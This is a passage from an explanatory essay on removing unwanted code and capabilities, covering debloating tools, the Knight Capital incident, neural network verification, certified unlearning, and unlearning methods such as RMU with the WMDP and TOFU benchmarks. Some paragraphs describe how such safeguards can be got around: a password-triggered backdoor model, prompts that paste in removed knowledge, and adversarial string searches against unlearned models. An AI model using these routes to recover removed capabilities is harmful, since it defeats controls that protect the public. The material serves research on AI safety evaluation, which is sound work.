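A debloating tool can delete code that the user needs or keep code that the user doesn't. Measuring both errors requires a reference version to compare with the tool's output. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) made reference versions by hand for *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*. Two people independently reduced each of 11 programs to a chosen feature, such as compressing files with `bzip2`, and kept the error handling for that feature. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

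Some of the evaluated tools rely on test runs. Others use static analysis and need only the command the user will run. If `mkdir` will always run with the option `-m`, every check for another option has a known result, so the tool can fill in that result and let the compiler delete the branches that become dead. This works the same way as removing the e-mail menu item from the photo program and then recompiling.

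| Tool | Evidence | Needed code deleted | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | Test runs | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | Test runs | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Test runs | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Test runs and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

The first four rows count lines and the last three count whole functions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable across the two groups, but the contrast is still very large. The static tools keep some unneeded code, as sound analyses usually do, though they weren't perfectly sound in practice. LMCAS deleted 48% of the functions that `date` needed.

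People decided which code counted as "needed" here, and they kept code that ordinary tests rarely run. For example, `mkdir` prints an error message when the operating system refuses to create a folder, as it might when the disk is failing. Cov deleted part of the code that does this. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests of the usual kind wouldn't have prevented this, because such tests vary the user's input but not the condition of the disk.

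Blade caused the most dramatic failure when it removed the check that makes `rm` skip the entries `.` and `..`, which stand for the current folder and the one above it. Blade then tested the altered `rm`, which deleted the system's `/bin` folder, where the basic commands are stored, and crashed Blade before it could finish.

Unwanted features can also survive. Brown and colleagues tried ten tools on 20 programs and compared the reduced programs with the originals on inputs for both the wanted and the unwanted features. Of the 90 reduced programs that reached this comparison, 25 crashed or gave wrong results, and 39 of the other 65 could still do something the tool was supposed to remove. Half of the attempts to remove Type I code succeeded, compared with about one in thirty attempts to remove Type II code. These successes are provisional, because Brown and colleagues tested each program for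 at most 12 hours and say their method can't guarantee soundness.

### Knight Capital's unused function

Leaving unused code in place can be just as dangerous if people treat it as though it were gone. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using in 2003, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

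The function, called Power Peg, was part of a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, two years after Knight stopped using Power Peg, its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the system and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it never ran.

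In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so that orders carrying the flag would go to the new code. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

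Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". These messages weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell.

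Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made things worse. The version left on those servers still contained Power Peg, so flagged orders began to trigger it there too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Power Peg did not run for nine years, but it could have run at any time, because it depended on a flag from outside the program, as the memory dump in the previous section did. Its disuse was a fact about the orders Knight had received so far, not about the program, and in August 2012 Knight began receiving orders with the flag set.

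Deleting Power Peg from every server would have prevented the loss. Knight had intended to do that, but mistakenly relied on the deletion without checking that it was complete.

### Dead and deactivated code in aircraft

Aviation has stricter rules about code that doesn't run. DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for certifying aircraft software, requires developers to write tests from the software's requirements and, for more critical software, to measure which code those tests ran. Developers must explain any code the tests missed. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code and deactivated code. If a requirement is missing, the code does something essential that nobody wrote down, and developers should add the requirement and tests for it, according to Rapita Systems, a company that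 sells testing tools. A debloating tool that relied on the same tests could delete that code.

"Dead code" has a narrower meaning in DO-178C than it does for compiler writers. It means code that is there by mistake, that no requirement calls for, and that can't run in any configuration the aircraft uses. Developers must remove it, then analyse what the removal affects and whether they need to repeat any tests.

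Developers leave deactivated code in a program on purpose. An ISO/IEC draft on programming languages lists unused parts of a library, diagnostic routines, and defensive code that runs only when hardware fails as examples. DO-178C allows deactivated code to stay but requires different evidence depending on its purpose. If the code should never run in any current aircraft, the developer must show by analysis and testing that it cannot run by accident. If it should run only in some configurations, such as aircraft with an optional instrument, the developer must set up those configurations and test the code in them.

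Power Peg would have counted as deactivated code under the aviation rules, since Knight knew it was there and had once wanted it. Knight would have had to show what prevented an order from triggering it. Nine years without it being triggered wouldn't have been enough, and Knight would have had to show it again after reusing the flag.

### Calls by a name computed at run time

Even a static proof needs to account for every place a call could come from, which is hard in some programs. `tar`, for instance, has one routine that reads through an archive and either unpacks each file or lists its name, depending on whether the main program passes it the address of `extract_archive` or `list_archive`. The routine's code contains neither name. In C this is manageable, because the main program has to name a function to pass its address, and the compiler can keep every function named this way.

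Languages such as Python, JavaScript and PHP let a program find a function by a name that it puts together while running:

```
command = read_request()
action = find_function("do_" + command)
action()
```

Suppose this program contains functions called `do_save`, `do_print` and `do_erase`. The name `do_erase` appears only where the function is defined, so a tool that looks for calls to it finds none. Yet the function runs whenever somebody sends the request "erase". A sound analysis has to assume that the last line could call any function whose name starts with `do_`. If the whole name came from the request, the analysis would have to keep every function the program can look up, and everything those functions use. The proof would still be valid, but the tool could delete very little.

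Many practical tools give up soundness here. They follow the calls they can identify and ask the programmer to list the exceptions. R8, which shrinks Android apps, uses such lists, called keep rules, to protect functions that a program looks up by name. If the programmer leaves out a function that the app needs, R8 may delete it. Safe removal therefore depends on the programmer's promise, as it does with `__builtin_unreachable()` in C. Brown and colleagues warn that tools for removing unused library functions, otherwise among the safest, have the same weakness.

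When a program computes the address of the function to call, RAZOR replaces the call with a list of the functions that the examples reached, plus any that its rules add. It stops the program if the address matches none of them. In an interpreter for the Perl language, one such call had at least 132 possible targets. The list can omit a function the program needs if neither the examples nor the rules cover it.

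Some languages also have a command, usually called `eval`, that runs text as code. If a program passes a user's request to `eval`, the user can still erase things after `do_erase` is deleted, because the request can contain the missing function. Similarly, a model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still answer questions about it from a textbook chapter pasted into the prompt.

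## What can be proved about a neural network

In one kind of neural network, a developer can remove unused parts with the same certainty as a compiler. A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, s)$, which outputs the sum $s$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a neuron with two inputs, $a$ and $b$:

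$$h = \max(0,\; 0.5a - 0.3b - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ always lie between 0 and 1, the sum is at most $-0.5$, which it reaches when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The neuron therefore outputs zero for every allowed input, and deleting it leaves the network's output unchanged. Researchers call such a neuron *stably inactive*. If $a$ and $b$ can go up to 3, the sum is 0.5 when $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, so the same neuron with the same weights is live.

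In deeper layers a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which makes the largest possible sum harder to find. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, find it with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear cases, and a variable $z$ that is either 0 or 1 can switch between them. For a neuron with sum $g$ and output $h$, the constraints are

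$$g = h - \bar h, \qquad 0 \le h \le Hz, \qquad 0 \le \bar h \le \bar H(1 - z), \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $H$ and $\bar H$ are constants at least as large as $h$ and $\bar h$ can ever be. If $z = 1$, then $\bar h$ must be zero and the output equals the sum. If $z = 0$, the output is zero and the sum is zero or negative. The algorithm writes these constraints for all the earlier neurons and then looks for the largest sum the neuron in question can have. It can stop early, because any negative upper bound proves that the neuron is dead and a single input with a positive sum proves that it isn't.

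Serra and colleagues tried this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The networks had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and the table gives averages for those with 100 neurons in each:

| Penalty on weights in training | Accuracy | Removed from layer 1 | Removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
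| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

None of 93 networks of various widths trained without the penalty had any removable neurons. The penalty pushes weights towards zero, so a neuron's constant can outweigh its inputs' combined contribution, and then its sum never changes sign. The search took six to eight minutes for each network of this width, and doubling the width roughly quadrupled the time. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) speeds up the search by testing all the neurons in a single integer program.

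The guarantee covers every possible setting of the 784 pixels, including random noise. A neuron that outputs zero for every digit anyone has ever written may still respond to noise, so the algorithm keeps it, just as a compiler keeps a function that never appears in ten years of logs.

Deleting a stably inactive neuron doesn't remove a capability, because a neuron that always outputs zero contributes nothing to any answer. Someone who wants to remove virology from a model instead needs a proof that no allowed input leads to a certain kind of answer. Verification tools for neural networks try to prove claims of this form.

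### Why a dead neuron can look alive

Suppose two neurons both compute $\text{relu}(x)$ for an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and a third neuron receives the first output minus the second, minus 0.5. The two outputs are always equal, so the third neuron's sum is always $-0.5$ and the neuron is dead.

Interval arithmetic, the way to bound a network that needs the least computation, fails to show that the third neuron is dead. It records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both outputs get the interval $[0, 1]$, their difference gets $[0 - 1,\, 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$, and subtracting 0.5 gives $[-1.5, 0.5]$. The upper end is positive, so the neuron appears to be live. The calculation includes the case where the first output is 1 and the second is 0, which no input can cause, just as a compiler's analysis of a program includes paths that no run can follow. The result is still sound, because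 the true value lies in the interval. But the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the intervals can become too wide to prove anything.

Better tools keep each bound as a formula in $x$. Let $x$ now range from $-1$ to 1, so that the ReLU bends in the middle of the range. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{relu}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x + 1}{2}$$

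Using the upper bound for the first neuron and the lower bound for the second gives

$$\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x) - 0.5 \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x - 0.5 = (0.5 - \alpha)\,x$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this can be as high as 0.5, which is no better than the interval. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is zero for every $x$, which is just enough to prove that the third neuron always outputs zero. Many verification tools search for good slopes this way. If that fails, a tool can split the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. The ReLU is a straight line in each half, so the formulas give exactly $-0.5$ in both. The drawback is that splitting on $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ cases.

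### How hard the worst case is

This growth is probably unavoidable. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds, a clause being something like "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

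$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - p - q - (1 - r)\big)$$

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can compute one such expression for each of $n$ clauses and add them up, and the puzzle has a solution exactly if some input makes the total $n$. A method that could quickly check every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, along with a great many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

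The construction has a catch, because a network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1. The clauses "$p$ or $p$ or $p$" and "not $p$ or not $p$ or not $p$" contradict each other, yet $p = 0.5$ makes both expressions equal to 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were meant to rule out such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that some fractions still got through. They used this expression instead:

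$$\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

The expression is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces $x$ to take one of those two values. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains this hard for networks with a single layer. The problem is hard because we don't know which ReLUs are active. Once that pattern is known, only linear constraints remain, and computers can solve those quickly.

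NP-completeness describes the worst case, and problems in practice can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$, but the tool could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search and proved several useful properties.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, studied networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. They proved that an algorithm that always gives the exact answer for these networks exists if and only if one exists for a problem about arithmetic with exponentials, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and which was still open when they wrote. If a small error is acceptable, though, finding the range of a network's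 output is again NP-complete.

### What verification tools can handle

The aircraft networks provide an example of a provable claim. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. One property is that if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast towards this one, "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. Each condition is an inequality, such as an angle between $-0.06$ and 0.06 radians. A proof of this property shows that "clear of conflict" is unreachable from every input in that region, even though nobody will ever test most of those inputs.

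Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 current tools did on networks with anything from about 100 to 138 million parameters (weights and constants). These are three of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Properties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 proved |
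| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | 200 | 123 proved |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 disproved |

The tool did worse on transformers that classified images, though they were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. The benchmark's designers had left out the easiest cases, but they also expected transformers to be difficult because transformers contain more kinds of non-linear calculation. Language models are transformers too, and the two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers. Each image property stated only that small changes to one picture's pixels wouldn't change its label.

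Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark can't reliably show whether they are correct, since its designers had removed nearly all the cases where they could find a counterexample. ACT came tenth overall, and the organizers counted ten of its answers to other problems as wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, although each one lost 15 times as many points as a right answer earned. The winner made a single mistake, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second and was written with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, made none. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that another program can check, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler.

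The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to a language model, but they only sort lists of 30 numbers into two classes. A separate model, which the tools never examined, had already turned each sentence into those numbers. For each property, variations of a sentence were generated and converted to numbers, and the property covers the smallest box containing all of them. The proof holds for every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

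*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token when the numbers representing a prompt shift very slightly. The method certified 40% of the samples at a radius of 0.002. It had certified 54% with a smaller safety margin, but testing showed that some of those certificates were wrong. Doubling the method's own error estimate left no wrong certificates in 450 checks. This is a sensible way to choose a margin, but it makes the certificates depend on testing. The radius is also so small that it may include no other real prompt.

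*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has a more rigorous result, but it covers only how GPT-2 closes quotation marks, and only for a declared set of prompts. The verified mechanism was a specially built replacement for GPT-2's own, and the original model's other ways of doing the same job were still there, frozen. This would be a serious gap for someone trying to remove a capability, because a correct proof about one mechanism doesn't rule out a second one that does the same thing.

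### No branch left untaken

A program can skip the code behind an `if`, but a *dense* language model, one that runs all its layers in full for every token, has almost nothing to skip. The main exception is the table of starting numbers for each token, where the model reads only the rows for tokens in the text.

Exact zeros are also rare, because many language models use smooth activation functions. SiLU, for example, computes $x/(1 + e^{-x})$. When the input sum is $-5$, a ReLU outputs zero, but SiLU outputs about $-0.033$. In exact arithmetic, SiLU outputs zero only when the sum is zero. Deleting a neuron with small outputs therefore changes the model a little. To show that the change doesn't matter, the developer would have to bound its effect through all the later layers, and the bounds get looser at each one.

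Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. Some of their layers contain many blocks called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The rest don't run, so their branches are untaken for that token. If the router always picks the two experts with the highest scores, an expert is dead exactly when at least two others outscore it at every position in every allowed prompt.

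A log of a billion tokens in which the router never chose expert 17 wouldn't prove that no prompt could make the router choose it. To prove that, the developer would have to bound the router's scores over all prompts. Even then, deleting expert 17 would only remove an expert that no answer had ever depended on. The experts that help with virology questions are live, and they also help with other subjects unless the developer trained them to handle only virology.

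### More prompts than anyone can try

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

$$(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is about the length of a paragraph. A machine that tried a billion billion prompts every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that a verifier who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are possible prompts. This is because, however many prompts the verifier has tried, a second model could give the same replies to all of them and a different reply to some prompt the verifier hasn't tried. A developer could build such a model on purpose by training it to reveal something only after a secret password.

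A verifier that can read the weights doesn't face this limit, because it can handle many prompts in one calculation, as interval arithmetic does for images. Agarwal and colleagues suggest approximating a transformer by a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a fixed number of states, which researchers know how to analyse. They work this out for a one-layer transformer. But the conversion starts from a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, there are about $10^{10}$ beginnings and as many endings, so the table has about $10^{20}$ entries.

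### Nobody can write down the claim

Suppose computing power were free. The developer would still have to give the verifier an exact statement to prove, and for a capability nobody has one. Because a language model gives every possible text some small probability, the statement would have to limit probabilities, perhaps like this:

$$\text{for every prompt } x \in X: \quad \sum_{y \in Y} P(y \mid x) \le \tau$$

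Here $X$ is the set of allowed prompts, $Y$ is the set of replies that would show the capability, and $\tau$ is a small number. $X$ can contain every prompt the system accepts, but $Y$ is hard to define because it would have to include correct virology in every language, in code, in verse and in hints that an expert would understand, and leave out virology that is harmless or wrong. A few inequalities were enough to define the aircraft property, but no known formula picks out these replies.

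The statement may also be false because a user can paste virology into the prompt, and any model that can copy text can repeat it, producing a reply in $Y$. The developer could exclude prompts that already contain the answer, but would then have to define "contain" to cover paraphrases, translations and sets of facts that imply the answer. A list of forbidden replies isn't enough, because whether a reply $y$ counts as evidence of the capability depends on the prompt $x$.

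One shortcut is to train a classifier to recognize dangerous replies and define $Y$ as the replies it flags. This makes the statement precise, but a proof would show only that the model rarely produces replies the classifier flags. If the classifier misses dangerous replies written in Welsh, the proof does not cover them either. The proof would still be valid, just as a compiler's deduction can be valid when it relies on a programmer's mistaken promise.

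### Where undecidability comes in

Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model on its own, though people sometimes cite it as the reason nobody can prove such things about these models. A model with fixed weights and a limited context (the text it can take into account at once) is a finite calculation. In principle, a program could list every possible prompt and the model's output probabilities in a table, then check it line by line. The obstacles are the enormous size of the table and the lack of a definition of what to look for.

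Undecidability returns when texts can be any length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) considers idealized transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. No algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts any text at all, even if the transformers have only two layers. The proof builds transformers that count letters. One of them might accept a text only if the numbers of a's, b's and c's satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, as three a's, four b's and five c's do. Other equations may have only gigantic solutions or none, and mathematicians proved in the twentieth century that no algorithm can always tell whether a solution exists. If texts have a maximum length, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many texts to check.

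A transformer can also gain unlimited memory by writing. *Chain of thought* is text that a model produces as intermediate steps before its answer. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on this text can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it can use the text as a record of the calculation so far. A model that can save files and run programs gains memory in a similar way. If its storage is assumed to be unlimited, Rice's theorem applies to the combined system of the model, its files and its programs. Real storage is limited, but a verifier would now have to account for every program the model might write as well as the model itself.

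### Certified unlearning

One line of research avoids the problem of defining a capability by proving something about training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, ask for a guarantee that nobody can distinguish a model after removal from one that never saw the data. As before, $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the never-exposed one. Removal is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

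$$P(\Theta' \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\Theta_R \in T) + \delta$$

and the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and removal. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, a property found in 1% of never-exposed models can appear in at most about 1.11% of unlearned ones. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so a property found in one never-exposed model in 10,000 could appear in every unlearned model without violating the guarantee.

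For small values this is a very strong guarantee, because $T$ can be any set of models, such as those that answer a virology question after a certain prompt or those that relearn virology within an hour of fine-tuning. No attack on the weights, including one nobody has thought of yet, can work much more often on the unlearned model than on the never-exposed one. A certificate therefore covers leftover information, unlike the compiler's proof, which holds even if a password remains in memory.

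The proofs need a model simple enough to predict how removing data would have changed it. Take a model with a single weight $w$, whose training minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data points 2, 4 and 9. The best value is their mean, 5. To remove the 9, look at the loss on the remaining points, $(w - 2)^2 + (w - 4)^2$. At $w = 5$ its slope is $2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 8$ and its curvature is 4. Newton's method, a standard way to find a minimum, changes $w$ by minus the slope divided by the curvature:

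$$w' = 5 - \frac{8}{4} = 3$$

This is the mean of 2 and 4, so the model is exactly what it would have been without the 9.

The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola. Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to linear models such as logistic regression, where the loss has a different shape and the step slightly misses the new minimum. That small error could reveal that the deleted data was once there, so they add enough random noise to hide it. They choose the amount of noise using an upper limit on the error. They can calculate this limit because the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and the penalty they add on large weights gives it a single lowest point. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) mentions a later variant that retrains the model whenever the calculated limit gets too high.

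Because neural networks have non-convex losses, their training can end in many different places. Leaving out some data may send it to a distant one, so a limit based on small steps no longer holds. The survey *SoK* calls this a key barrier and lists several ways around it, most of which combine noise with either approximate Newton steps or further training. Many proofs for such methods assume a known limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this limit is hard to compute for modern networks, so the proofs in effect exclude them.

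The alternative it develops first shrinks the model's weights, if necessary, until they lie within a chosen distance $C$ of zero. If a model never exposed to the removed data goes through the same step, the two models can be at most $2C$ apart, however they were trained. The method then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, adding noise at every step until the remaining difference is hidden. In one version the number of steps is $\ln(1.25/\delta)$, or about 12 when $\delta = 0.00001$. The certificate compares the result with a never-exposed model that has received the same treatment.

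The cost is damage to everything else the model learned. Suppose a developer wanted to hide a difference of size $\Delta$ with one dose of noise. A standard formula from differential privacy, the field that supplied the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition, gives the typical amount to add to each weight:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is nearly $10\Delta$. In a model with a billion weights, the noise would move the model as a whole by about $300{,}000\Delta$. The noise also disturbs abilities other than virology, such as grammar and arithmetic, and the fine-tuning has to repair these from the retain set. In the extreme case, the developer replaces every weight with a random number and trains again from the beginning, which certifies removal perfectly but is what unlearning was meant to avoid.

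Even a perfect certificate does not establish whether the model can do virology. A developer might remove 200 research papers on dangerous viruses and obtain a certificate with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ close to zero. If a model trained without those papers would still answer 70% of virology questions correctly, because the retain set includes textbooks and encyclopedia articles, the certified model should also score about 70%. The certificate is still correct, because the papers no longer influence the model. To claim that the capability is gone, the developer would also have to show that nothing in the retain set teaches virology, alone or in combination. Certified unlearning cannot show this, because it takes the forget set as given.

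## What prompt tests show after unlearning

Certified unlearning needs either a very simple model or a lot of noise, so language model developers mostly use methods with no guarantee. They fine-tune the model until it stops giving the unwanted answers, then prompt it to check whether the change worked.

### How the main methods work

Training normally adjusts a model's weights to lower its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$. *Gradient ascent* instead raises the loss on the forget set, so that the old answers become less likely.

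Gradient ascent on its own tends to badly damage the model. Each step lowers the token's score by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.1 when the old answer has a probability of 90%, and 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.1%. Gradient ascent therefore has the strongest effect on answers the model has already stopped giving, and because the loss has no upper limit, the process has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried it on biographies of fictional authors. The model's other abilities soon collapsed, and it wrote gibberish.

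Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), eases off as it succeeds. Let $r$ be an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. In effect, this multiplies gradient ascent's push by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.002 once it is a thousand times less likely. Developers usually add a second term that penalizes mistakes on the retain set. One variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model. Another, AltPO, also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers.

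Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it under the name CUT. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its now usual form:

$$\alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z(x_r) - z_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

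Here $z$ stands for the changed model's activations at a chosen layer and $z_0$ for the original model's. The text $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The direction $u$ is random but fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term trains the model to turn every text about, say, dangerous viruses into the same meaningless activations, which leaves the later layers little information to use. The second trains it to keep its original activations on all other text, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ balance the two terms. Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it.

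All of these losses train the model to change its outputs or activations on the forget set, and some also train it to keep them the same on the retain set. None of the training steps involves a search for other routes to the capability. A compiler deletes a function only after listing every place it could be called from, but an unlearning run targets only the texts in its forget set, and the developer hopes that the change carries over to similar material. It often carries over quite well. Li and colleagues used a forget set of biology papers that included none of the test questions, yet the model's scores on those questions fell sharply.

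A low score can come from a change that has little to do with the subject being unlearned. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced RMU's random direction with one representing positive sentiment. The model's score on questions about biological and computer weapons fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, about as low as with a random direction. Its success rate at recognizing negative reviews also fell, from 82.5% to 43.9%. Evidently, a large enough shift in the activations was sufficient to spoil the answers, whatever its direction.

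Dang, Hoang and colleagues found a related side effect of unlearning, in which a single word from the forget set could spoil the model's answer to a harmless question. They compare such words to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and conclude that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. The side effect fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that had lost the knowledge might also answer badly when those words appear.

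### A test of dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions at a cost of more than $200,000. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the released set has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the experts asked about related knowledge instead, such as earlier steps in the same kind of work.

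Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biological and computer-security knowledge from two open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
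| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The models' scores also fell by a similar amount on 122 biology questions that had been held back as too sensitive to publish. The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but scores fell heavily in two of its subjects, virology and computer security, where RMU removed introductory material as well.

A score near 25% means the model no longer picks the right letter more often than chance in this format. It doesn't show that the model matches one that never learned the subject, and Li and colleagues had no such model to compare it with. A model that never learned the subject but knew ordinary biology might well score above 25% by ruling out some wrong options.

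They did try a stronger attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model answer. The attack succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. This is encouraging, but they tested only two questions, one from each subject.

### A test with a never-exposed model

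Unlike WMDP, the benchmark *TOFU* includes a comparison with a never-exposed model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The never-exposed model gets the same fine-tuning without those authors.

For each question about a forgotten author, the test computes a *truth ratio*:

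$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer, reworded}}$$

The test adjusts the probabilities for answer length. A model that knows the author tends to have ratios well below 1. The test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the never-exposed model's and reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value *Forget Quality*. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a score below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of one.

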